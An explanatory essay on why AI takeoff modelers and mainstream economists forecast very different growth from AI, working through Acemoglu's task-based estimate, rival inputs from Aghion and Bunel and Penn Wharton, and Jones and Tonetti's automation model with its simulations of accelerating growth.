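# Why AI takeoff modelers and mainstream economists forecast such different growth

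## The size of the disagreement and the economics needed to follow it

Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, economists and AI researchers have published many forecasts of how much artificial intelligence will add to economic growth. The lowest estimates are less than a tenth of a percentage point a year, while the highest forecasts are for the world economy to grow by 30 percent a year, about ten times its recent rate. Most forecasters start from the same growth models, the ones taught in universities. Their results differ because they make different assumptions about what AI will be able to do and how the rest of the economy will respond.

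Tom Cunningham, an economist who has worked at OpenAI, lists fourteen of these forecasts, dated March 2023 to September 2025, in the main table of a draft compendium, *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025). Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reprints Cunningham's chart comparing "AI Insiders" with "Economists and Institutionalists". The economists almost uniformly expect AI to add less than 3 percent a year, while the insiders expect much more, up to 30 percent. The economists Moll and Imas report in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026) that among the insiders, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has spoken of 10 to 15 percent a year, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner of 30 percent and more. Moll and Imas think 4 to 5 percent is a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, since double-digit growth would need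 several separate conditions to hold at once.

### Putting the forecasts on one footing

These numbers do not all measure the same thing. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a year. Labor productivity is output per worker or per hour. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labor and capital combined, so its growth is the part of economic growth that extra workers and machines do not explain. These measures can grow at noticeably different rates. According to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, US GDP has grown by about 3 percent a year since 1947 and productivity by about 2 percent.

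A rise in TFP usually brings a larger rise in GDP, because firms that can get more out of their machines buy more machines. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024) estimates that AI will raise TFP by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. A rise of that size would increase GDP by 0.93 to 1.16 percent once the capital stock has grown in response. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD)'s two figures for the United States have a similar ratio. Multiplying a TFP forecast by about one and a half gives a rough GDP equivalent, if hours worked stay the same.

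The table below compares a few of the forecasts in Cunningham's compendium. Besides those from Acemoglu and the OECD, it includes forecasts from the bank Goldman Sachs, the Penn Wharton Budget Model (a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania), and GATE, a model from the research institute Epoch AI. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024), also in the table, simulates the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform every task people can.

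| Forecast | Published figure | What it measures | Extra growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.66% over ten years | US TFP | under 0.1 point (about 0.1 for GDP) |
| Penn Wharton | 1.5% by 2035 | US productivity and GDP | 0.15 point |
| OECD | 0.25 to 0.6 points a year | US TFP | 0.4 to 0.9 points of labor productivity |
| Goldman Sachs | about 1.5 points a year | US labor productivity, for ten years after wide adoption | 1.5 points, starting date open |
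| Korinek and Suh | 18% a year | total output growth after full automation | about 16 points, in the 2040s |
| GATE | 30% a year by 2035 | total growth of world output | about 27 points, at that date |

Cunningham lists the figures in the last two rows, 18 and 30 percent, under "Annual Excess Growth", but they are total growth rates, which include ordinary growth. The 18 percent is also a long-run rate that Korinek and Suh's model economy settles into once machines can do everything, which takes 20 years in that scenario, so it is not a forecast for the decade to 2035.

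Mixing annual rates with ten-year totals leads to errors. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026) gets a "25-fold difference" between Acemoglu and Korinek by dividing 18 percent a year by 0.71 percent over ten years, a figure from an earlier version of Acemoglu's paper. With both figures as annual rates, the ratio is about 250. The article also charts every forecast applied to the US economy with 2 percent underlying growth, which is a fair way to compare their size. On this baseline, an extra 0.1 percentage points a year leaves the economy 1.23 times as large after ten years, while an extra 30 points leaves it 16 times as large.

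Forecasts also vary with the range of technologies they cover. Cunningham lists the consultancy McKinsey's forecast as 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points a year, while Acemoglu quotes McKinsey as forecasting 1.5 to 3.4 points for AI and other automation technologies together.

### Growth rates and levels

Small differences in yearly growth rates compound. An economy growing 2 percent a year is 1.35 times as large after 15 years. At 4.7 percent it doubles, at 16.6 percent it grows tenfold, and at 30 percent it becomes 51 times as large. Over 30 years, the same rates multiply it by 1.8, 4, 100 and about 2,600. Moll and Imas therefore recommend first deciding how much richer people will be in 15 years, and then working out the growth rate. They suspect most people would arrive at lower rates that way.

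Explosive growth is growth about ten times the modern rate. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines it as a year in which real gross world product is more than 30 percent above its highest value in any earlier year. Measuring from the earlier peak means that a quick recovery from a collapse doesn't count.

A technology can raise the level of output once or raise its growth rate permanently. Suppose an economy grows at 2 percent a year, and AI raises its output by 10 percent over ten years and then has no further effect. Growth is about 3 percent for that decade and then returns to 2 percent, but the economy stays 10 percent larger than it would have been without AI. Economists call this a level effect. In a growth effect, growth stays at 3 percent. The data for the first decade look the same, but output is 34 percent above the 2 percent path after thirty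 years and 63 percent above it after fifty.

Some forecasts contain both a level effect and a growth effect. In the compendium's summary of a 2023 article by Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek, AI makes cognitive workers 30 percent more productive, and cognitive work is 60 percent of the economy, so the level of output rises by 18 percent. Faster innovation also adds one percentage point to annual growth. Productivity nearly doubles in 20 years, compared with a rise of 33 percent without AI.

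### An economy with two tasks

Most of the models in this debate are task-based: output comes from many tasks, and either people or machines carry out each one. Two tasks are enough to see how such a model works. Imagine a country that produces only meals. Machines process the food and people cook it. There are 100 machines and 100 workers, and each does one unit of work a year. With x₁ for the amount of processing and x₂ for the amount of cooking, output Y is

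Y = [½ x₁^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ x₂^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

This is a two-task version of the production function in Korinek and Suh. The symbol σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Korinek and Suh set it to 0.5 in their main simulations, which simplifies the formula to Y = 2x₁x₂/(x₁+x₂). The country starts with an output of 100.

At the start, each task accounts for half of all costs, so the cost share of processing is one half. Because machines do the processing, this is also the country's task coverage, the share of valuable work (counted by cost) that machines do. Cost shares can be used to estimate how small changes affect output. If every machine does 10 percent more, output rises by about half of that, or 5 percent (the exact figure is 4.8 percent). If a better kitchen layout gets more meals out of the same machines and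 cooks, that gain is an increase in total factor productivity (TFP).

The table below gives the country's output as it builds more machines. The middle column shows output when only people can cook, and the right-hand column shows it when machines can cook as well as people do.

| Machines | Output, people cook | Output, machines can do both tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 133 | 150 |
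| 400 | 160 | 250 |
| 1,000 | 182 | 550 |
| 10,000 | 198 | 5,050 |

While people do all the cooking, the first hundred extra machines add 33 units of output and the ninth hundred add fewer than 2. Output never reaches 200, however many machines are added. Cooking is the bottleneck task, which some economists call a weak link. Processing falls from half of costs to 9 percent at 1,000 machines because it has become abundant and cheap. Spending therefore shifts toward cooking, the task that has not improved. This is called a Baumol effect, after the economist William Baumol.

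The bottleneck's tightness depends on σ. With 1,000 machines and 100 cooks, output stays at 100 if σ is close to zero, reaches 182 at 0.5 and 316 at 1, and would be 550 if the two tasks were perfect substitutes. Adding machines can raise output only up to a ceiling if σ is below 1, but without limit if σ is 1 or higher, though each machine still adds less than the one before unless the tasks are perfect substitutes.

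The right-hand column has no diminishing returns, even with σ still at 0.5. Returns diminished earlier because the country kept adding one input to a fixed amount of another. Once machines can cook, the country can divide new machines evenly between the tasks and keep the proportions right, so every extra hundred machines adds 50 units of output, however many it already has. Output is then half the combined number of machines and workers. Korinek and Suh's formula simplifies in the same way, to Y = A(K + L), where K is capital, L is labor and A is the level of technology.

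The effect on growth comes from reinvestment. Suppose the country spends a fifth of its output on new machines, each of which takes one unit of output to make, and machines last forever. If only people can cook, growth is 9 percent in the first year, falls to 2 percent by the tenth, and then approaches zero. If machines can do both tasks, growth is 10 percent every year.

Full automation removes the ceiling on growth, but how fast the economy grows still depends on how much people invest and what a machine costs. Halving the price per machine would raise growth to 20 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu do a similar calculation for the real economy, assuming no technological progress and a saving rate of 20 percent. They find that growth passes 30 percent a year if the computing needed to do one worker's job costs about $15,000 or less.

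### Inputs that money can and cannot multiply

Machines in the example are an accumulable input because the country can get more of them by reinvesting what it produces, which it can't do with cooks. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* makes the case for fast growth largely in these terms. It argues that labor is probably the only key input that an economy cannot now scale up in line with its own growth, so making labor accumulable would change how the whole economy grows.

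Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, places this in a longer history. Before the Industrial Revolution, output depended on land and labor. Land was scarce, and the population grew until wages fell to subsistence. In the industrial age, output has depended on capital and labor, Y = A·F(K, L), and labor has been scarce. With AGI and capable robots, the labor input becomes L + M, where M is machines that can replace human labor. Investment can increase both K and M.

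Cunningham's later draft, *Taking AGI Literally* (2026), starts with 100 million AI workers and doubles their number every year, so the effective US labor force nearly doubles each year too. In a standard model where labor earns two thirds of income, doubling labor multiplies output by 2^(2/3), or about 1.59. (The draft puts the increase at only a third, which looks like a slip.) The extra output then adds to capital, and before long the economy is doubling about once a year.

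Land, minerals and energy could still become the next bottleneck. Korinek and Suh add a fixed supply of minerals to their model and find that growth eventually stops if technology doesn't improve. But if AI improves machine designs as well as doing the work, doubling all inputs more than doubles output, and the growth rate can keep rising.

Modelers also differ in how they determine when machines become able to do new tasks. Some assume a date or a pace, which economists call exogenous automation. Others derive the timing from investment, research or computing power, which makes automation endogenous. These models often use effective compute, the computing power that goes into AI, adjusted for better algorithms. Korinek estimated in 2024 that each year the computing power behind the leading systems grew fourfold and algorithms became 2.5 times as efficient, so effective compute grew tenfold.

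### The two camps

Growth economists are academic and institutional macroeconomists, such as Acemoglu and the staff of the OECD and the central banks, who study AI with standard growth models. Takeoff modelers, many of them at AI-focused institutes such as Epoch AI, model how growing computing power and AI research feed back on AI progress and output. Cunningham's "AI Insiders" are a wider group than the takeoff modelers because they include company heads who have published no model.

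The labels describe a tendency with many exceptions. Korinek and Suh are economists, and the same model of theirs produces growth of about 2 percent a year under business as usual and 18 percent after full automation. Growth economists also disagree with each other. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares Acemoglu with Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who use the same formula with different inputs. Aghion and Bunel's median estimate, 0.68 percentage points of TFP growth a year, is about ten times Acemoglu's. Cunningham wrote in 2026 that he had only recently begun to take AGI literally, and that he expected his economist friends to find the resulting ideas obviously wrong and his AI friends to find them obviously right.

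The groups disagree less in surveys than in their published models. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the general public about the US economy. The median respondent in every group expected GDP to grow by 2.5 percent a year, so the typical AI company employee evidently does not share Amodei's expectations. The usual official and private baselines are somewhat lower, at 1.7 to 2 percent.

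The models differ mainly in what they assume about these points:

- how much of today's work AI will be able to do and how soon, and whether the modeler assumes that path or derives it from computing power;
- how strongly the tasks left to people hold back total output;
- whether AI automates research too, so that growth can feed on itself;
- how quickly firms adopt AI and invest in it, what people then buy, and how much of the gain appears in measured GDP;
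- whether the forecast is conditional, that is, whether it takes for granted an event such as AI becoming able to do all human work;
- how much weight past growth rates deserve.

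## Estimating AI's effect from the tasks it touches

The lowest forecasts come from a method that treats AI as a way to cut costs. The forecaster estimates what share of the economy's work AI will make cheaper, and by how much, then multiplies the two. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2024, released the best-known version as a working paper in April 2024 and published it in the journal *Economic Policy* in 2025.

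### Hulten's theorem

The method rests on a result that the economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978, which generalizes the cost-share rule from the two-task economy: when one activity becomes slightly more productive, TFP rises by that improvement multiplied by the activity's share of the economy. For an economy made of many tasks, the formula is

d ln TFP = Σᵢ sᵢ · d ln aᵢ,

where sᵢ is the share of total costs that goes to task i and d ln aᵢ is the proportional improvement in that task. If AI affects a group of tasks, this becomes

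TFP gain ≈ (GDP share of the affected tasks) × (average cost saving in those tasks).

Suppose an economy spends 5 percent of its resources on bookkeeping, and AI makes bookkeeping 10 percent cheaper. That saving frees 0.5 percent of the economy's resources for other uses. If firms were already spending sensibly, the last dollar spent on each task added about the same amount of output, so total output rises by about 0.5 percent wherever the freed resources go.

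This reasoning works for small changes because they barely alter the cost shares. A large change can alter the shares a lot, and the result then depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ.

### From four numbers to 0.66 percent

Acemoglu splits each half of the formula in two, which gives four inputs:

- **Exposed tasks, 20 percent.** Eloundou and colleagues, in a study published in 2024, rated how much of each work task AI could do, with GPT-4 helping to assign the ratings. Acemoglu weights the ratings by what each occupation earns in the United States.
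- **Share of those tasks worth automating, 23 percent.** Svanberg and colleagues (2024) studied computer vision, meaning software that interprets images. They found that in the other 77 percent of exposed tasks, AI would cost more than it saved.
- **Saving in labor costs, 27 percent.** This is the average from two 2023 studies. Noy and Zhang found a gain of 40 percent in professional writing, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found 14 percent in customer service.
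- **Labor's share of costs, 53.5 percent.** AI saves on wages, but firms also pay for buildings and equipment. This figure comes from labor shares by industry.

The arithmetic is short:

20% × 23% = 4.6% of the economy's tasks

27% × 53.5% = 14.4% average cost saving

4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66% higher TFP after ten years

In a plain-language version for Fortune (2024), Acemoglu explains why so few tasks qualify. Construction, cleaning and craft work involve too much contact with the physical world, while psychiatry and much of entertainment and academia depend on social contact.

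Forecasters who use this method have to state which tasks will get cheaper and by how much, so others can check both. The method also shows how much a large forecast requires. Even if AI affected every task in the economy, a 14.4 percent cost saving would add only about 1.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. Some of Acemoglu's assumptions also favor a higher estimate. He applies savings from writing and customer service, where AI does well, to all the affected tasks, and he assumes that AI takes on every task worth automating within ten years.

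The simple formula is also accurate enough for changes of this size. With the same cost saving, an exact calculation using the kind of production function introduced earlier gives a gain of 0.67 percent if σ is close to zero and 0.72 percent if σ is 1. The formula would be a poor guide to the much larger changes that takeoff modelers have in mind. If AI cut costs by 90 percent in half of all tasks, the formula would give a gain of 45 percent, while the exact gain would be 82 percent if σ is close to zero and 216 percent if σ is 1.

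### Easy and hard tasks

Acemoglu thinks 0.66 percent may be too high, because the productivity studies tested AI on tasks that are easy to learn. In an easy task, such as checking that a computer program runs, success is clear, so an AI system can learn from results. Hard tasks, such as choosing a treatment for a patient with several illnesses, depend more on context and have no objective measure of success, so AI learns mostly by copying people who do similar work.

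Acemoglu estimates that at most 73 percent of the exposed tasks are easy and assumes that AI saves a quarter as much in hard tasks as in easy ones. The average gain is then 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.25, or about 80 percent of the original, which lowers the ten-year TFP gain from 0.66 to 0.53 percent. The corresponding upper limit on the GDP gain is 0.90 percent. He calls these assumptions speculative, but they have little influence on the result. If AI saved nothing in hard tasks, the TFP gain would still be 0.48 percent.

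### The same formula with other inputs

In *AI and Growth* (2024), Aghion and Bunel put larger numbers into the formula and get a gain of 6.8 percent over ten years. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's estimate, from Arnon's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (September 2025), lies between the two.

| Input | Acemoglu | Arnon | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share of the economy | 20% | 40% | 60% |
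| Share of exposed tasks worth automating | 23% | 23%, rising later | 50% |
| Saving in labor costs | 27% | 25%, rising to 40% | 40% |
| Adoption | complete within ten years | gradual | complete within ten years |
| TFP gain | 0.66% over ten years | 1.5% by 2035 | 6.8% over ten years |

The tenfold gap can be traced to particular inputs using the MIT Stone Center's comparison. Raising the exposed share from 20 to 60 percent increases Acemoglu's result from 0.66 to 2.0 percent. Raising the share worth automating from 23 to 50 percent then brings it to 4.3 percent, and the larger saving in labor costs brings it to 6.4 percent. The remaining difference comes from the labor share, which Aghion and Bunel put at 57 percent. They took that figure from Acemoglu's first draft, and it also explains why his April 2024 estimate was 0.71 percent.

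The evidence for these changes varies in quality. The 60 percent exposure figure comes from a 2023 study by Pizzinelli and colleagues, who looked at the abilities jobs require. Two studies that rated tasks directly found 18.5 and 19.9 percent. Aghion and Bunel also have to assume that the exposed share of GDP is about the same as the exposed share of tasks, which the Pizzinelli study doesn't show.

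Arnon gives a better reason to think 20 percent is too low. Eloundou and colleagues sorted tasks into five bands: AI could do none of the work, less than half, 50 to 90 percent, 90 to 99 percent, or all of it. For convenience, they gave the bands scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. According to Arnon, Acemoglu read these scores as the share of the work that AI could do. He counted a task as exposed only if that share was more than half, so he left out the middle band, which has a score of 0.5. Arnon includes that band and gets 40 percent. If this account is right, Acemoglu's misreading left half of the exposed work out of his estimate, and correcting it would double the TFP gain to 1.3 percent.

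Aghion and Bunel have a good case on profitability. Svanberg and colleagues' 23 percent is based on costs at the time of their study, so using it for a whole decade assumes that AI gets no cheaper. If computing costs fall by 22 percent a year, which is one estimate of the recent trend, about half of the exposed tasks become worth automating within ten years, rising to about 80 percent if costs fall by 50 percent a year. Acemoglu tested a further fall in the cost of chips and still got a TFP gain of only about 0.9 percent, whereas a profitable share of 50 percent would give 1.4 percent.

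Aghion and Bunel reach cost savings of 40 percent by adding a study in which programmers became 56 percent more productive and by using a later, higher figure for customer service. Acemoglu considers the programming result less likely to apply broadly. All of these estimates also treat a productivity gain as an equal cost saving, which is roughly accurate only for small gains. A worker who becomes 40 percent more productive does the same job at 29 percent lower cost.

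With 40 percent exposure, a profitable share of 50 percent and Acemoglu's other two inputs unchanged, TFP rises by 2.9 percent over ten years, or about 0.3 percentage points a year. That is more than four times Acemoglu's estimate and less than half of Aghion and Bunel's. It falls within the OECD's range of 0.25 to 0.6 points a year for the United States.

Timing also affects the comparison. Arnon multiplies the long-run gain by an adoption rate based on earlier technologies such as personal computers and cloud computing, which 40 to 50 percent of workers were using after a decade. On this basis, Arnon projects that AI will add 0.01 percentage points to TFP growth in 2025, 0.18 in 2030 and about 0.2 at the peak in 2032. The boost then fades, except for a lasting 0.04 points because the industries most exposed to AI also tend to grow faster. TFP is 3.7 percent higher by 2075 than it would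 be without AI, but its long-run growth rate barely changes. Aghion and Bunel likewise expect the boost from automating production to end once the whole economy has adopted AI.

Researchers at Anthropic applied the same kind of accounting to data on how people use its model Claude. They estimated that current AI models could add 1.8 points a year to US labor productivity growth and 1.1 points to TFP growth, as TIME reported. The TFP estimate is about 17 times Acemoglu's. They assumed that AI would spread fully through the economy within ten years, while Acemoglu assumed it would take on only 23 percent of exposed tasks.

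Much larger forecasts can also start from this formula. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) varies the inputs across three scenarios for the years to 2030. In the most extreme one, AI affects half of all tasks and people use it in 60 percent of the cases where it could help. The MIT Stone Center converts the three results into TFP gains of 0.12, 0.51 and 2.10 points a year.

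### What the estimate leaves out

Acemoglu counts the productivity gains from AI taking over people's tasks and from AI helping people with the tasks they keep. He leaves out improvements to work that machines already do, which he calls the deepening of automation, new kinds of tasks, and faster scientific progress. The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues that Acemoglu has left out the channels most likely to produce large effects.

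Acemoglu leaves out deepening because, he argues, generative AI affects different tasks from the ones that robots and earlier software automated. Tabarrok replies that the technology behind chatbots also trains robots, steers cars and detects credit card fraud. He adds that much of the growth in the second industrial revolution came from using electricity, better machine tools and cheaper steel to improve work that machines already did. Acemoglu says that his estimate covers all of AI, including computer vision, which is hard to reconcile with a reason based on generative AI alone. Korinek and colleagues also leave out deepening but acknowledge that it could be important.

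Acemoglu accepts that the gains from new tasks could be larger than the savings on existing work. But he doubts that AI research is currently aimed at creating new tasks for workers, and he expects some new tasks to be harmful, such as making deepfakes or manipulative advertisements. He illustrates the possible effect with a study of social media in which each $53 of revenue per user comes with $19 of harm. At that ratio, harmful activities that raised GDP by 2 percent would make people worse off by the equivalent of 0.72 percent of their consumption.

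Tabarrok objects that Acemoglu quantifies the possible harm but not the possible benefit, and that he gives no evidence that social media is a good guide to what AI will create. The 0.66 percent figure includes neither the harm nor the benefit. Acemoglu himself thinks the benefit could be considerable. He told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, that new tasks are the real way for AI to complement people.

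Acemoglu leaves out AI-driven science because large advances "do not seem likely within the 10-year time frame". Tabarrok thinks Acemoglu should have given more than a single sentence to what may be AI's largest effect, since better research tools can speed up further research. Aghion and Bunel also exclude it and say their estimate may therefore be a lower bound. Korinek and colleagues include faster research and find that it adds well under 1 percent to labor productivity by 2030, even in their extreme scenario, because research still depends on physical work. They regard this as a likely minimum because their model omits some of the ways in which research and automation reinforce each other. Their finding supports Acemoglu's choice for the next few years but provides little evidence about the 2030s.

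Tabarrok also criticizes the inputs for the channels that Acemoglu does count. Acemoglu applies exposure ratings and productivity studies from the time of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to a whole decade. Tabarrok points out that a list of exposed jobs drawn up in 2018 would probably have left out graphic design and creative writing, which were near the top of such lists a few years later. Acemoglu's "no more than 0.66%" is therefore a ceiling only for the effects he counts, and only if AI's abilities and costs stay close to what those early studies found.

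### Acemoglu's position in 2026

In June 2026, Lichtenberg reported that Acemoglu still expected a TFP gain of about 0.55 percent over the next decade, with firms profitably automating about 5 percent of tasks. *Any ‘huge productivity boom’ from AI will take longer than tech expects* (Hemmadi, 2026) covers an April talk in which Acemoglu said that widespread automation would not arrive in the next few years. In May, according to Digital Today, he said his view had changed little in two years, though he named AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, as one of the things to watch.

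The productivity data so far fit his forecast. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper mostly completed in June, concludes that AI's effect on total US productivity growth appears small. Most firms were using AI little or not at all. But these data would also fit much higher forecasts. The scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, which range from modest to extreme, diverge almost entirely after 2027.

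In July 2026 Acemoglu signed an open letter calling for more research into AI's economic effects, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026). Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced the letter, which warns that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. He could sign it and still hold a low forecast, because the letter concerns what could happen if AI becomes radically more powerful. The month before, he had told Lichtenberg that huge productivity gains from automation would require "something close to AGI", and that he doubted such systems were near.

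## Growth models in which unautomated tasks set the pace

Acemoglu's method gives the gain from a fixed list of tasks that AI makes cheaper. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, growth economists at Stanford, have built a model in which the list keeps growing and automation also speeds up research. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), they find that automation makes growth accelerate, but slowly, because weak links, the tasks that only people can do, still hold back output.

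The paper is a preliminary draft, and its numbers have changed between versions. The figures below come from the March 29, 2026 version unless the text gives another date.

### How the model works

The economy has a fixed set of tasks, all of them essential. Jones and Tonetti set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3, so the bottlenecks are tighter than in the two-task economy, where σ was 0.5. Within a single task, however, machines and people are perfect substitutes. The output of one task is

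Y = mK + hL,

where K is the number of machines that firms assign to it, L is the number of workers, and m and h are the amounts that each machine and each worker gets done. If a machine costs twice as much to rent as a worker costs to hire, firms automate the task once a machine does twice as much as a worker.

When a machine takes over a task, it costs the same per unit of output as the worker it replaces, so the switch saves nothing at first. The savings come later, because machines keep improving and workers hardly do. If machines gain 3.6 percent a year on people, the paper's estimate for US business since 1950, a machine will do the task at half a worker's cost after 20 years, even if wages and machine rental prices rise at the same rate. Acemoglu leaves out this deepening of automation, which provides nearly all the benefit of automation in Jones and Tonetti's model.

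Because the set of tasks is fixed, the model also has no new kinds of work, and technology changes only how existing tasks are done. Farmers, for example, have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and a plow, and now with a GPS-guided tractor.

The economy spends a fixed share of its output on research, which produces the ideas that improve machines. In the version of the model that continues past patterns, every 1 percent added to the stock of ideas makes machines about 4 percent more productive and people half a percent more so. Research uses the same mix of machines and people as everything else, so automating production automates research to the same degree. Better machines raise output, higher output pays for more research, and research improves machines. Jones and Tonetti call this a flywheel. The feedback is slow because ideas become harder to find as they accumulate,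 and because the tasks left to people hold back research as well as production.

### What automation has contributed since 1950

To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti needed to know what share of tasks machines did in each decade, which no statistical agency records. They considered hiring research assistants to comb through the literature on each industry. Instead, in a step they call "heroic", they used ChatGPT's Deep Research, which searches for sources and writes up the results. For each sector, they asked it to list at least 100 essential tasks that people could in principle do and that had existed since at least 1950. They then asked it how far firms had automated each task at ten-year intervals, and averaged the answers.

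In US private business, the estimated share of tasks that were automated rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. That means machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

The next step is to separate people getting better at their tasks from people having fewer tasks to do. As machines take over tasks, the same workforce concentrates on what is left, and each worker's contribution to output rises even if nobody becomes more skilled. In the model, an automation rate of 1.7 percent a year produces a gain of 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or about 2.4 percent a year, from concentration alone. The official data imply a total gain of 2.3 percent. So improvement in people's own abilities, plus all other sources of productivity, comes to about −0.1 percent a year. What remains of TFP growth must come from machines:

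TFP growth = (people's improvement + other sources) + capital's share of income × machines' lead over people

1.2% ≈ −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%

Machine productivity grows faster than human productivity in every sector Jones and Tonetti study, by at least 3.2 percentage points a year and by as much as 9.5 points in computers and electronics. Near-zero productivity growth for people is less odd than it sounds, because the official statistics have already removed the effect of better education. In Jones and Tonetti's example, a graduate today would probably not be much better than one in 1950 at writing essays or inverting matrices without a computer.

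These leads are lower limits if firms tend to automate the tasks that use the most labor. Jones and Tonetti defend that assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that work people find hard, such as arithmetic or chess, is often easy for machines, while walking and seeing are easy for people but hard for machines.

They then calculate what would have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but machines had kept improving at the tasks already automated. At least 87 percent of the TFP growth since then would not have happened. The automated tasks become so cheap that further improvement hardly matters, as in the two-task economy when only people could cook. In the calculation for US business, capital's share of income falls almost to zero by 2023, compared with an actual share of 42 percent.

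The 87 percent figure drops to 57 percent if σ is 0.1 and rises to 134 percent if σ is 0.5, which would mean that everything except new automation was lowering productivity. The ChatGPT estimate matters even more than σ. If the true automation rate was half what ChatGPT reported, the minimum lead of machines over people in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and Jones and Tonetti give no figure for lost growth in that case. Their finding that machines improve at least 3 points a year faster than people therefore relies heavily on a language model's judgment of how much work firms had automated in years such as 1957.

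Jones and Tonetti warned in their January draft that this estimate was the "weak link" in their results. The draft put the lead at 5 points or more and attributed essentially all TFP growth since 1950 to continued automation. They plan to refine the instructions and repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary.

### Two simulations of the future

Jones and Tonetti run the model forward from 2020 under two scenarios. The first continues the past trend, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. The second treats AI as a break with the past and assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they did in the computer industry, 9.5 points a year faster than people. The table also includes newer results from slides for a talk in May, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026). Growth rates are for income per person.

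| Simulation | Growth in 2020 | Growth in 2040 | Income in 2040, compared with steady 2% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past patterns, March draft | 2.0% | 2.2% | 3% higher |
| Past patterns, May slides | 2.0% | 2.3% | 4% higher |
| Computer-industry pace, March draft | 4.2% | 9.6% | 2.4 times as high |
| Computer-industry pace, May slides | 4.7% | 13.0% | 3.2 times as high |

If past patterns continue, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, according to the March draft's introduction. (Its chart seems to show growth reaching that rate by about 2060.) Income in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be without acceleration. A forecaster looking at the next 15 years would have trouble telling this economy from one without AI.

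At the computer industry's pace, growth passes 6 percent in 2030 and approaches 10 percent in 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always require people. A real economy would run short of land or energy first, so the equations no longer describe one at that point. But growth would pass 30 percent a year before then, so the same model can produce both the slow forecast and explosive growth.

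This faster simulation starts with 4.2 percent growth in 2020, a pace the US economy has not kept up, so its dates already don't match events. It makes more sense to count years from the break. Growth reaches 6 percent after about ten years and nearly 10 percent after 20, and the explosion comes after a little under 40. If machines everywhere began improving at the computer industry's pace in 2026, the explosion would come around 2065.

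The two simulations differ so much because the feedback between output and research is stronger in one than in the other. Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of this feedback by Φ. In the long run, 1 percent more output funds enough research to raise output per person by Φ percent. If Φ is above 1, each round of feedback is larger than the last and growth eventually explodes. If Φ is below 1, growth settles at Φn/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth.

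In this simulation, whether growth eventually explodes makes little difference to the next few decades. Φ is 2.06 at the computer industry's pace and 0.95 under past patterns. With population growing 1 percent a year, a Φ of 0.95 leads to growth of 19 percent a year, about the same as in Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy, but only in the very distant future. In the January draft, Φ under past patterns was above 1 and growth eventually exploded. Yet income in 2060 was only 19 percent above the no-acceleration path in that draft, compared with 13 percent in the March version.

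### The last few percent of tasks

The historical data can't show what happens to the hardest tasks, so Jones and Tonetti simulate three possibilities.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, if people always have to do 3 percent of tasks, growth rises for decades and then falls to 0.5 percent a year, the assumed rate at which people improve. Machines eventually do everything else at almost no cost, so output depends entirely on the human tasks. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that seems safe from automation for at least several decades, such as caring for a confused dementia patient through the night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class.

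If machines can do every task by some date, output no longer has a ceiling, just as in the two-task economy once machines could cook. Because the machines also keep getting better, growth explodes.

In the intermediate case, their baseline, the share of tasks left to people shrinks toward zero but never reaches it. Capital's share of income stays close to its current level, and Φ determines whether growth explodes. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) presents a related model in which automation depends on accumulating data. It also has a long tail of human tasks that disappears slowly. Once capital can accumulate too, the model produces explosive growth while wages stagnate in the long run.

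If past patterns continue, the three paths look the same for the next 75 years, so whether machines could ever do everything hardly affects a forecast for 2050. At the computer industry's pace, it matters within about 40 years.

### Objections to the model

Dominic Coey argued in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (March 2026) that the model was a reasonable way to measure past automation but would not change the minds of people who expect fast growth. He saw nothing particularly "AI" about it, since a growth economist of ten years ago would have recognized all its parts.

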